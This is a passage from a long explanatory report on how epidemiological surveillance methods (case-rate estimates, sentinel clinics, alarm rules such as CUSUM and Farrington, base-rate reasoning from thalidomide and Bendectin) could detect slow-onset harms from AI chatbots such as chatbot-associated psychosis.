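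The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. The author assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in these categories:

77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

The author rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year. But ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. If the cases were spread over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

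The assumption of 150 people has some support, because the survey also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3 percent for twins and 1.2 percent for Michaels, against true rates of about 0.4 and 1.3 percent. But people often hide a psychotic episode and don't hide their first name, so the same method may undercount episodes. It already underestimated twins by about a quarter, perhaps because a co-worker might not know that someone has a twin.

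Respondents may also have applied the label too freely. The author could classify 66 of their descriptions and set aside six that did not sound psychotic. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had only picked up strange ideas. Only six had become fully psychotic without any known risk factor. The author therefore put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate rests on six people whom the author knows only through their acquaintances, and chance alone could easily have halved or doubled their number.

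The strict definition also excludes most of the patients Vanderbilt's raters counted. Eighteen of the 28 had existing symptoms that a chatbot made worse, and only the three catalyst cases come close to meeting it.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt | Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a case | A patient whose notes suggest that chatbot use may have contributed to any psychiatric symptom | A patient with psychosis whose notes suggest that chatbot use made it worse | Anyone who, in a reader's opinion, showed signs of AI psychosis |
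| Cases | 38 | 28 | 77 |
| Denominator | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 215,712 mental health patients | 623,400 people close to respondents (estimated) |
| Period | 33 months to June 2025 | 40 months to April 2026 | Not fixed, treated as one year |
| Cases per 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The rates from Vanderbilt and the reader survey are nearly identical only by coincidence, since Vanderbilt's describes patients over more than three years and the survey's describes the general public over a supposed single year. The Danish rate also happens to equal the 0.07 percent of weekly users in whom OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI counted those signs whether or not a chatbot had anything to do with them.

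Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers the Danish rate from 7.0 to 2.0 per 10,000, much closer to Vanderbilt's 1.3. Most of the apparent gap between the two services therefore comes from the case definition. The remaining difference could have many causes. For example, Vanderbilt's denominator may include more people with mild conditions.

The Danish figures can be roughly compared with the reader survey because the service has a catchment population, a known number of residents from whom its patients come. Eleven cases among 1.4 million residents over 2.8 years is about 3 per million a year, or 1 in 350,000. The survey's loose rate is about 35 times as high, and its strict rate 3 to 4 times as high. Part of the gap must come from people who never reached a psychiatric service or whose clinicians never recorded a chatbot, and part from readers who counted friends with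 odd beliefs. Blog readers' friends may also use chatbots more than the average Dane. The data can't separate these explanations, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the Danish and survey figures, or even outside them. The same calculation isn't possible for Vanderbilt's cases because an American medical center has no fixed catchment. Some of its patients travel a long way, and many people who live nearby go elsewhere.

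### A better sentinel design

A few changes would make a record search more like HIV surveillance. One is to make it prospective, collecting data from a set date onward instead of looking back through old notes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) calls for this kind of surveillance. It analyzes 185 accounts from people who came forward about themselves or someone close to them. Such accounts can show how a harm unfolds, but they have no denominator, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to come forward.

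The organizers would choose sites before looking for cases, and would include rural areas, poorer districts and clinics that have never reported a problem with chatbots. They would keep the same sites from year to year and report any new ones separately, so that cases added by new sites would not be mistaken for a rising trend. The sites should probably include general practices, since many people with depression or anxiety never see a psychiatrist.

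At intake, clinicians would ask every new patient the same questions about chatbot use, whatever the diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI-associated psychosis should be a clinical category, suggests that clinicians assessing new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behavior ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. It recommends recording which products the patient uses, how often and at what hours, whether use disrupts sleep, and how attached the patient has become. Asking every new patient would go further than this and show how common heavy use is among patients with other conditions.

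The wording has to stay the same and match what analysts later report. In early 2026, for example, a survey asked members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* presents the same answers as the share who had encountered anyone using AI for mental health. The first is a possible harm and the second is only exposure, so it is unclear what the 33 percent measures. The German question has a different limitation. It asks about lifetime use, so a person who has truthfully answered yes can never later answer no, and the share of users would keep rising for years even if current use were falling. A question about the past month would be better for following trends.

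**A known catchment population** lets analysts calculate cases per 100,000 residents and compare patients with the people around them. As an invented example, suppose a region has 400 first psychotic episodes a year, and a household survey finds that 15 percent of residents of similar age talk to a chatbot for more than an hour a day. If heavy users were at no greater risk, about 60 of the 400 patients should be heavy users, give or take 7 by chance. A count of 90 would stand out. If the clinic didn't ask patients about chatbot use, analysts would see only the total, which varies by about 20 a year by chance, and 30 extra patients would be hard to notice. The excess would still not prove that chatbots caused psychosis, because people who are becoming psychotic may turn to chatbots for answers.

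The household survey in this example serves the same purpose as the surveys that corrected the estimates from HIV clinics. It need not happen every year, but without it the clinics have nothing to compare their patients with.

Clinicians also need an agreed case definition. *An Echo Chamber of One* treats this as a precondition for surveillance and suggests a Delphi process, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions until its members largely agree. The panel would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have experienced the condition. Until there is a definition, sites could record exposure and symptoms separately, without yet judging whether they are connected. If the definition later changed, analysts could apply the new one to old records.

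The first year of data from such a system would be misleading, because recorded chatbot use would jump as soon as clinicians began to ask about it. The baseline could start only after the question had become routine. Some patients would deny heavy use or misjudge it. Detecting rare harms would also require pooling data from many sites. Vanderbilt found about eight cases a year among more than 200,000 patients, and even if asking directly multiplied that by five, a small clinic would rarely see one. Pooling would also let researchers publish the categories that the Danish team had to withhold.

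Some services already have most of what they need to serve as sentinel sites. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust with a catchment of about 1.3 million people, plans to search its anonymized records for mentions of chatbots and to review a set of records from patients with psychosis (*Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*). Like the earlier searches, this one will find only what clinicians wrote down. Adding a question to the intake form, there or in Central Denmark, would be a small change compared with building a new network. Clinics will not see people who lose skills or jobs without becoming ill, so those harms need other sentinels, such as young workers in occupations that use AI heavily.

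## Setting the alarm: baselines and thresholds

Once a clinic network or a company has regular counts, analysts must decide how high a count must be to prompt an investigation. Health agencies automate this decision because they follow so many counts. Public Health England was analyzing over 12,000 series a day when Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) tested its alarm rules in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. The rules differ in which past counts they use as the baseline, and in whether they use each week's count alone or combine evidence from several weeks.

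To see how these choices affect the detection of a slow-onset harm, suppose clinics in a region record an average of 100 visits a week for some complaint, with a standard deviation of 10. A new harm then raises the average by 1 each week, to 101 in week 1, 110 in week 10 and 152 after a year.

### Moving averages

The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) has three simple rules, which work on daily or weekly counts. The simplest is C1:

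C1 = (current count − mean of the previous 7 counts) / standard deviation of those 7 counts

It raises an alarm above 3. C2 uses the same formula and threshold but skips the two most recent counts before the current one, so that the start of an outbreak does not inflate the baseline. C3 combines three successive values of C2 and raises an alarm above 2:

C3 = sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over the current count and the two before it

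These rules need very little past data. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a Brazilian system that used C1 and C2, with baselines of 8 and 12 weeks, because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the older records.

A short, recent baseline is a poor choice for detecting slow growth. In the example, the previous seven counts are on average four weeks old, so the current count exceeds their mean by only 4, or 0.4 standard deviations. With C2, the excess is 6. Because the baseline rises as fast as the count, the excess is the same in week 500 as in week 10.

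C1 would still raise occasional alarms by chance. If the counts follow a bell curve, it passes 3 in about 1.5 percent of weeks when nothing is changing and in about 3 percent of weeks during this rise. An analyst who looked into such an alarm would find a single high week and probably dismiss it.

A large outbreak also leaves the baseline too high for a while. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, applied C1 to German *Salmonella* reports from 2011. Just after an outbreak linked to sprouts, the threshold was so high that C1 would have missed a smaller one. A burst of news coverage could raise the baseline for AI incident counts in the same way. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* describes a test of C2 and C3 on daily counts of news stories about diseases. Analysts could apply these methods to stories about AI harms, but they would mostly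 detect bursts of coverage, and each burst would hide smaller rises that came soon after it.

Moving the baseline further back helps. If the same seven-week baseline ended 26 weeks earlier, its counts would be 30 weeks old on average and the excess would be 30, or three standard deviations. But analysts would then be comparing summer with winter, so they would need to model seasonal variation.

### Seasonal regression

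The Serfling method, which influenza programs have used for decades, fits a smooth yearly wave to several years of counts. The French public health agency's version, which Pelat, Bonmarin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods*, has this form for week *w*:

expected value = *a* + *b*·*w* + *c*·cos(2π*w*/52.17) + *d*·sin(2π*w*/52.17) + *e*·cos(4π*w*/52.17) + *f*·sin(4π*w*/52.17)

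The term *b*·*w* is a long-term trend. The cosines and sines repeat once or twice a year, which is 52.17 weeks. Each week a program fits the formula to the previous 261 weeks, leaving out the highest 15 percent of values because they probably come from epidemics. It flags the current week if its value is above the range that should contain 95 percent of ordinary weeks.

The Farrington method is a more flexible regression. Salmon and colleagues called it the method of choice at European public health institutes. In its improved form, the model is:

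log(expected count) = *a* + *b*·*t* + seasonal term

It allows counts to vary more than independent cases would, and it gives past outbreak weeks less weight instead of discarding them. It also leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline. An alarm follows when the exceedance score reaches 1:

score = (count − expected count) / (threshold − expected count)

The 26-week gap helps detect slow harms. In week 26 of the example, the baseline still contains only counts from before the rise, so the excess is about 26, or 2.6 standard deviations.

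But the trend term can cancel this advantage. If the rise continues for five years, it fills the whole baseline, and the model fits it as normal growth and projects it forward. The software that Salmon and colleagues describe includes a trend only if the trend is statistically significant and the baseline covers more than three years. The version that Noufaily and colleagues tested almost always includes one.

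### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. Analysts fix the baseline once and keep a running total of how far the counts have exceeded it. Each week they subtract an allowance, so that small chance excesses do not build up:

new sum = max(0, old sum + count − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the shift that analysts want to catch quickly. In the example, an allowance of 5 is suited to a lasting increase of 10 visits a week, and a common choice of threshold is five standard deviations, or 50. Without chance variation, the sum stays at zero until week 6, when the count of 106 is 1 above the baseline plus the allowance. It then grows by 1, 2, 3 and so on:

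| Week | Average count | Excess over previous seven weeks | Cumulative sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 105 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 110 | 4 | 15 |
| 14 | 114 | 4 | 45 |
| 15 | 115 | 4 | 55 (alarm) |
| 52 | 152 | 4 | 1,128 |

The alarm comes in week 15, though chance could move it by a few weeks. A lower threshold would trigger it sooner but cause more false alarms, and no rule can reduce the delay below a certain minimum for a given false-alarm rate. The sum was last at zero in week 5, which gives a rough date for the start of the problem. Dividing the sum by the ten weeks since then, and adding the baseline and allowance, gives an estimate of the average weekly count over that period: 100 + 5 + 55/10 = 110.5.

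Most of the cumulative sum's improvement over C1 comes from the fixed baseline. Suppose analysts judged each week's count on its own, but always against the original baseline of 100, with an alarm at 130. The average count would not reach 130 until week 30, but about half the time a chance peak would trigger the alarm by week 19, only a little later than the cumulative sum would.

Adding up the evidence matters more when a harm causes a small increase that then stays the same. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the average number of observations before an alarm for a cumulative sum with these settings and for a rule that flags any single value more than three standard deviations from the baseline:

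| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-value rule | Cumulative sum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast as the single-value rule, with fewer false alarms. The single-value rule is slightly faster for large shifts, so factories often run both. Both rules in the table are set to detect falls as well as rises, so analysts who test only for rises would get about half as many false alarms.

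The chapter also describes a "headstart", in which the sum begins at half the threshold instead of zero. Factories use it after repairing a machine, in case the repair did not work. It cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, but false alarms come every 430 observations on average instead of every 465. An AI company that had just updated a chatbot to reduce a harm could use a headstart for the same reason.

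Disease counts change with the seasons and over time, so a fixed average of 100 is rarely realistic. Salmon and colleagues describe a version that uses the prediction of a seasonal regression instead. Each week the program adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the count in an outbreak divided by its probability in normal times. For counts that follow a bell curve, this amounts to subtracting the baseline and half the expected shift, as in the simpler formula. Salmon and colleagues set the threshold for *Salmonella* so that the chance of a false alarm within a year was below 10 percent.

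### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model assumes that each week belongs to one of two states, normal or epidemic, which nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own typical count and its own probability of continuing into the next week. The model calculates the probability that the current week is epidemic, given the sequence of counts so far.

Suppose the average weekly count is 100 in the normal state and 120 in the epidemic state, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. An epidemic week has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, and a normal week has a 2 percent chance of leading to an epidemic one. A single count of 115 would not be remarkable, but it is 2.7 times as likely in the epidemic state as in the normal state. If the probability of an epidemic is 5 percent before the first such count, three weeks in a row at 115 raise it to 13, then 29, then 51 percent.

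If the averages stay fixed at 100 and 120, this model also detects the slow rise. Without chance variation, the probability of an epidemic passes 50 percent in week 15, the same week the cumulative sum detects the rise. But programs usually estimate the averages from recent data. The French agency bases the normal average on the lower 80 percent of the past five years' values and the epidemic average on the rest. When a count grows steadily, the latest values are always the highest, so the model would tend to class recent weeks as epidemic for as long as the growth lasted, whether or not it was harmful.

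### Growth that is not harm

Every rule that detects the slow rise would also detect a harmless one. If visits rose by 1 a week because the clinics were hiring doctors, the cumulative sum would also reach its threshold in week 15. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts and found 2.75 times as many false alarms in series with a long-term upward trend. Noufaily and colleagues found that Public Health England's method, which had no trend term, raised many more false alarms on some rising series. They recommended adding the term.

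That is good advice for agencies looking for outbreaks that last a few weeks. But for a slow-onset harm, the trend may be the harm itself. A model that removes all steady growth can detect only an acceleration, and one that removes none will raise an alarm about every growing clinic. Analysts cannot tell from the counts alone which growth to remove, so they need other information.

Dividing counts by a measure of exposure solves part of the problem. Like the English analysts of helpline calls, the French agency uses shares, tracking influenza as a share of all coded emergency visits. This removes growth from new hospitals or extra doctors, but not growth from doctors recording a complaint more often.

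If analysts know when recording changed, they can adjust the baseline for it. During a dangerous *E. coli* outbreak in Germany in 2011, reports of a different infection, campylobacteriosis, also rose. Salmon and colleagues attribute this to greater awareness and more testing. The reporting system kept no record of how many tests laboratories had done, so the researchers could not divide cases by tests. Instead, they added a term to the model for the ten weeks of heightened awareness, which raised the expected count for that period. Analysts could do the same for a month of news stories about chatbots and delusions. It would be much harder for awareness that grows over several years, because its effect on reports looks the same as a slow-onset harm.

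### What simulated outbreaks show

Researchers compare alarm rules by adding artificial outbreaks to real or simulated counts, so that they know what each rule should detect. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) created 310 outbreak patterns that lasted 1 to 32 days and added 5 to 50 cases. They inserted the patterns into emergency-department counts from King County, Washington, starting on many different dates. They set every method to average one alarm per 100 days in the original data. C1 detected 34 percent of the outbreaks, C3 36 percent and C2 39 percent. Two weighted moving averages detected 41 and 45 percent, and a regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and trend detected 54 percent.

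All six methods did poorly unless cases rose quickly and by a lot. When a syndrome that averaged 35 visits a day doubled for one day, the regression detected the increase 84 percent of the time. When the same extra cases were spread over two days, it detected the increase 55 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the type of outbreak. Mathes, Lall and colleagues had even less success with New York City data in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (2017). Their best method that used only timing found 19 percent of the added outbreaks, with false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary days.

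Some of the longer outbreaks in King County counted as detected only because a chance alarm fell within them. At one alarm per 100 days, a rule that raised alarms at random would have about a 28 percent chance of "detecting" a 32-day outbreak. For a year-long harm, the chance would be 97 percent. Sensitivity measured this way is therefore almost meaningless for slow harms. A fairer test would compare how often a rule raises alarms during the harm with how often it raises them at other times.

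The regression detected 85 percent of outbreaks in the quietest King County series, which averaged 2 cases a day, but only 28 percent in the busiest, which averaged 60. Faverjon, Schärrer and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Simulation Based Evaluation of Time Series for Syndromic Surveillance of Cattle*, that small epidemics were hard to detect in series of Swiss cattle records with high counts. Pooling data from many clinics can still help, because a diffuse harm adds cases at every clinic, as in the example of the 400 practices, whereas these simulated outbreaks added the same number of cases however busy the series was.

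The false-alarm rate an agency will accept can change which rule is best. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2009) simulated hepatitis A outbreaks in Western Australia, where the real data had only 31 cases in 150 days. The table shows the percentage of outbreaks detected, out of 64 small, loosely clustered ones that averaged eight cases each. The false-alarm rate is the share of days without an outbreak on which a rule raised an alarm.

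| Rule | False alarms on about 5% of days | False alarms on about 1% of days |
|---|---:|---:|
| C1 | 56.3 | 10.9 |
| C2 | 85.9 | 10.9 |
| C3 | 96.9 | 26.6 |
| Cumulative sum, 14-day baseline | 96.9 | 75.0 |
| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 100 | 93.8 |

The comparison is unfair to C1 in the last column, where its actual false-alarm rate was 0.04 percent, far lower than for the other rules. But C2 scored just as low with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent. The hidden Markov model had an advantage because it included cases in neighboring postcodes and the other rules did not. Data from neighboring areas would help little with a chatbot harm that doesn't cluster geographically. The model was slower than C3 at the looser setting, with an average delay of 5 days compared with 3.

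Studies disagree about how well the EARS rules perform. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* reports that C1 and C2 raised no alarm on 97.2 percent of days in six series without outbreaks, and judges all three rules as good as methods with long baselines. Noufaily and colleagues put the figures at 92 percent for C1, 83 for C2 and 81 for C3, compared with 98 for Farrington. Over a year, that would be about 69 days with false alarms for C3 and 7 for Farrington. Part of the gap probably comes from the Noufaily team's use of overlapping seven-day totals, which vary less from day to day than separate counts do and so make the threshold too low. False alarms can be even more frequent with real data. When Gerbier-Colomban and colleagues tried EARS rules at the hospital in Lyon, the versions that detected every influenza season also raised false alarms on between 7 and 75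 percent of ordinary days.

The cumulative sum also did poorly in some tests. In those by Bédubourg and Le Strat, its basic version detected 80.5 percent of outbreaks but raised false alarms in 44 percent of weeks without one, while the improved Farrington method detected 43.3 percent with false alarms in 1 percent. The cumulative sum's false alarm rate was far above the textbook's one in 465 observations. The textbook figure assumes independent counts and an exactly known baseline, but the simulated series had trends, seasons and extra variation, and the researchers used the software's default settings. They still suggest that cumulative sums may be important where detecting gradual events is critical.

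No single rule was good at everything, so some agencies combine several. For the 2015–16 influenza season, the French agency applied three methods to three sources of data in each region. The system declared an epidemic if all nine results indicated one, and a "pre-epidemic" if at least 40 percent did. Epidemiologists could overrule it, and did in 44 of 462 weekly regional decisions.

None of these studies simulated a harm that grew for years. The longest outbreaks in King County lasted about a month, and Faverjon and colleagues limited theirs to 12 weeks because they wanted early detection. The argument for using a cumulative sum with a fixed baseline is therefore mainly mathematical.

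### The history that AI data lack

C1 and similar rules suit sudden changes, such as the jump in grief on Reddit when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. For slow harms, a cumulative sum on a fixed baseline or a regression with a long gap and no automatic trend term works better. Both need a stable period to estimate the baseline.

Even a small error in that baseline can cause false alarms. If analysts set it at 100 when the true average is 105, the cumulative sum will raise a false alarm after 38 weeks on average, because the error has the same effect as a real shift of half a standard deviation. An average estimated from eight weeks of independent counts would typically be off by 3.5 through chance alone. Reducing that error to 1 takes about 100 weeks of counts, and longer if they vary by season. Published regressions use much more data. The Serfling model in *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory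 infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* uses 522 weeks of records from Ecuador.

Most AI data fall short of this. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so no data series on its effects could fill a five-year baseline. Rowe and colleagues' Reddit collection covers 18 months. A long record is also not enough if the way of measuring changed during it. The French agency discarded its emergency data from before 2010 because coverage was not yet stable. By that standard, the psychiatric notes from Denmark and Tennessee would lose most of their value as a baseline, since clinicians were becoming more aware of chatbots throughout.

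Records of outcomes are more promising than records of AI. Health systems counted depression visits and first psychotic episodes long before chatbots, and employers and schools have old records too. Analysts could set a baseline from those years and watch for departures from it. However, the pandemic disrupted many health records in the years just before ChatGPT, so analysts might have to use the years before 2020 and then decide how much of any later change came from the pandemic. *Online detection and quantification of epidemics* also notes that seasonal regression works best on a seasonal background with distinct outbreaks, but a slow-onset harm produces none.

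Baselines have to start now for anything that can be measured only by AI companies or by new questions asked at clinics. Analysts should then keep the original baseline even if they update the model. Salmon and colleagues suggest re-estimating the normal level once a year to save computing time, which is sensible for infections but would gradually make a slow harm part of the normal level. Even a baseline from 2027 would include whatever harm chatbots were already doing, and no later correction could remove it, so the alarm could detect only harm added afterward.

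## Base rates and false alarms

Some harms can be detected without a long baseline or an alarm rule, because the outcome almost never happens otherwise. Thalidomide is the best-known example. This sedative went on sale in 1956, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. On May 4, 1961, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered a baby whose hands grew almost directly from the shoulders. He had seen nothing so severe in seven years of practice. He delivered a second baby with such defects on May 24 and a third on June 8. All three mothers had taken thalidomide, and the hospital stopped using it that month, as NEH's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects* recounts.

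Doctors call a missing limb amelia, and a limb without its middle segments phocomelia. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* reports that the two conditions affected 1.41 and 0.62 births per 100,000 between 1968 and 2006, or about 2 combined. If McBride's hospital delivered 500 babies in those five weeks (an invented figure), the expected number of cases was 0.01, and the chance of three or more was about one in 6 million. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends this kind of calculation for suspected drug reactions. If the drug had instead caused three extra cases of a defect that affects 2 percent of babies, the hospital would have had about 13 cases instead of the expected 10, and such a count typically varies by 3 through chance alone.

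Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new type of malformation in 0.17 percent of Hamburg newborns and no increase in other malformations. That is roughly 80 times the later combined rate of amelia and phocomelia, though the Hamburg figure also includes babies with other defects, such as missing ears. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives the evidence that established thalidomide as the cause. Lenz and Knapp found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug. Another team found that 34 of 50 had, against 2 of 90 mothers in a comparison group. Even with such a striking defect, about 10,000 affected children had been born by the time most countries removed the drug, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

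Even a very slow harm can be noticed if its outcome is rare. In the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, Jan Vandenbroucke describes a young woman with a rare vaginal tumor. Her mother correctly suggested that the cause was diethylstilbestrol, a drug she had taken during the pregnancy two decades earlier. If the illness had been common, probably nobody would have made the connection.

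### When the outcome is common anyway

When an outcome is common, many cases can follow the use of a drug by coincidence. Up to 25 percent of pregnant women in the US took Bendectin, another drug for nausea in pregnancy, at the peak of its use. If 3 percent of babies have some birth defect, then among 100,000 births, about 750 babies with defects would have had a mother who took Bendectin, even if the drug was harmless. Thalidomide had recently caused birth defects, so each of those families would have had a plausible reason to blame Bendectin.

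*FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) reports that medical journals then printed letters linking Bendectin to birth defects, newspapers took up the story, and law firms advertised for clients. In 1980 an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies. Eleven found no association and two suggested a weak one, and the committee concluded that the data as a whole showed none. By 1983 the manufacturer faced more than 300 lawsuits and was paying $10 million a year for insurance, against $13 million in income from the drug. It stopped selling Bendectin that year. McBride also turned against the drug, known in Australia as Debendox, and was later found to have falsified data (UNSW Embryology, *William McBride*, 2016).

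Birth defects were as common in 1985–87 as they had been in 1978–80, when Bendectin use was at its peak. This is good evidence against a large effect. If the drug had doubled the risk, the national rate should have dropped by a fifth once a quarter of pregnant women stopped taking it. A 5 percent increase in risk would have produced a drop of only about 1 percent, which would be easy to miss. Meanwhile, hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87. The second period begins two years before the drug was withdrawn, so other causes may have contributed, but many women had probably stopped taking it by then.

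Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues modeled how likely voluntary reports are to reveal a new drug reaction in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*. The probability was generally low, and they concluded that a discovery made this way implies a strong link between the drug and the illness. Thalidomide greatly raised the risk of a rare outcome, which made its harm easier to detect. Harm is harder to detect when a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness, which is one reason the painkiller rofecoxib could cause heart attacks for years without any doctor noticing a pattern.

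### Sorting AI harms

The same test separates AI harms that a few cases can reveal from those that need a count and a baseline.

| Outcome | How common without AI | What a few cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| Grief over a discontinued AI companion | Impossible | That the harm exists |
| Delusion about a named chatbot | Impossible | That delusions have a new subject |
| First psychotic episode of any kind | About 27 per 100,000 adults a year | Very little without a baseline |
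| Depression or loneliness | Very common | Almost nothing |

The subject of a delusion is weak evidence about its cause. At Vanderbilt, many of the patients with delusions about AI had no recorded chatbot use. People with psychosis have long built their delusions from whatever is around them, including radio, television and satellites. Someone who would once have believed that the television was sending them messages may now believe it of a chatbot. Delusions about ChatGPT, which nobody could have had before 2022, can therefore appear without any increase in the number of people with psychosis. The limb defects caused by thalidomide, by contrast, added to the usual number of malformations.

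The details of a case can still help. A transcript may show a chatbot encouraging a false belief night after night in someone with no earlier symptoms. Such a transcript can persuade a clinician that the chatbot contributed to that person's illness, but it does not show whether psychosis has become more common.

The more people use a product, the more of them will fall ill soon afterward for unrelated reasons, and these cases can be mistaken for harm caused by the product. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* makes this point about a vaccination campaign that reached 82 million people. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users developed psychosis at the average rate for adults, about 240,000 would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and journalists could find many alarming stories among them.

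### How many extra cases of psychosis would show

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found an average of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95 percent confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, there would be about 372 new cases a year in a region with 1.4 million residents of that age. Chance would typically move the count by about 19, the square root of 372.

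Suppose that chatbots cause one extra case per 100,000 people a year, which is the strict estimate from the Astral Codex Ten survey. That adds 14 cases a year, fewer than the typical chance variation. Over several years the extra cases add up faster than the chance variation does. If analysts accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, they need *n* years, where:

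14*n* = 1.645 × √(372*n*) + 0.84 × √(386*n*)

The first term on the right sets the threshold, and the second puts the expected count far enough above it that the observed count will exceed the threshold 80 percent of the time. The answer is about 12 years.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that analysts know the true baseline exactly. An estimate based on ten years of earlier records would typically be off by about 6 cases a year. The chance of detecting the increase would then level off at about 74 percent, however long analysts waited. The formula also assumes that the yearly counts vary only by chance. If other factors doubled their variance, detection would take 24 years even if analysts knew the baseline exactly.

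The same increase would be obvious for a rarer outcome. We would expect about 9 cases of phocomelia among 1.4 million births, give or take 3. One extra case per 100,000 births would raise the count to about 23.

Pooling data from the whole United States solves the problem of chance variation. The country's roughly 200 million residents aged 18 to 64 would have about 53,000 new cases a year, give or take 230 by chance, and chatbots would add 2,000. But 2,000 is less than 4 percent of the total. A new diagnostic manual, better insurance coverage or a few hundred new clinics could easily change the count by that much, and a larger population would not remove such errors.

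Jongsma and colleagues show that studies based on population registers, which cover every contact with a health system, found 9.64 times as many non-affective psychotic disorders (schizophrenia and related conditions) as studies that counted people arriving at a particular service. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.7 to 31.8, and the two kinds of study often covered different places. Even so, a 2.7-fold difference is far larger than a 4 percent effect. Regions should therefore compare their rates only with their own past rates, and only while the counting method stays the same.

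A larger harm would show within a year if the people affected received new diagnoses. The survey's loose estimate of one case per 10,000 people a year would add 140 cases in the region of 1.4 million, more than seven times the typical chance variation. But many of those people would not receive a new diagnosis, since more than half of the people whose cases the survey's author analyzed already had a psychotic illness or had only picked up strange ideas. If new diagnoses did not jump, that would therefore be evidence against a large wave of new psychosis, but not against chatbots making existing illness worse.

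Analysts could shorten the wait by counting a rarer outcome. Suppose a narrower case definition covered only a tenth of ordinary first episodes but all of those caused by chatbots. The region would expect 37 cases a year instead of 372, and an extra 14 a year would take about 16 months to detect instead of 12 years. The definition could not mention chatbots, because analysts would then have no baseline from before chatbots existed. It might cover first episodes after age 40 in people who do not use drugs. Nobody yet knows whether chatbot-related cases are concentrated in such a group, and choosing the group after looking at the cases would make false alarms more likely.

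### A thousand counts at once

A surveillance system for AI harms would have to follow many outcomes in many places and age groups. Suppose it checks 1,000 counts every week, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That gives 10 false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If one real harm begins each year and the system has an 87 percent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 600 is real.

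Public Health England's 12,000 daily series would produce about 240 false alarms a day at the 2 percent rate that researchers found for the improved Farrington method. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) cites another program that received 35,000 statistical alerts a week.

A stricter threshold makes smaller harms harder to detect. A 1 percent false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the baseline. Reducing 520 false alarms a year to one requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations, so a harm must be nearly twice as large to stand out in a single week. When an outcome is rare, a few cases can still exceed such a threshold. Someone watching 1,000 hospitals like McBride's would see three of these limb defects in five weeks by chance only about once in 550 years.

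The stated false-alarm rate can also be badly wrong. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested a common way of monitoring vaccines, which compares illness after vaccination with past rates in the general population. The false-alarm rate was supposed to be 5 percent, but in some scenarios every comparison that should have shown no effect raised a false alarm. Adjusting for age and sex, and calculating past rates from people who had just visited a doctor, reduced the rate to around 50 percent. The main problem was that vaccinated people differ from the general population in ways unrelated to the vaccine. Heavy chatbot users probably differ from other people at least as much.

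### The record of cancer clusters

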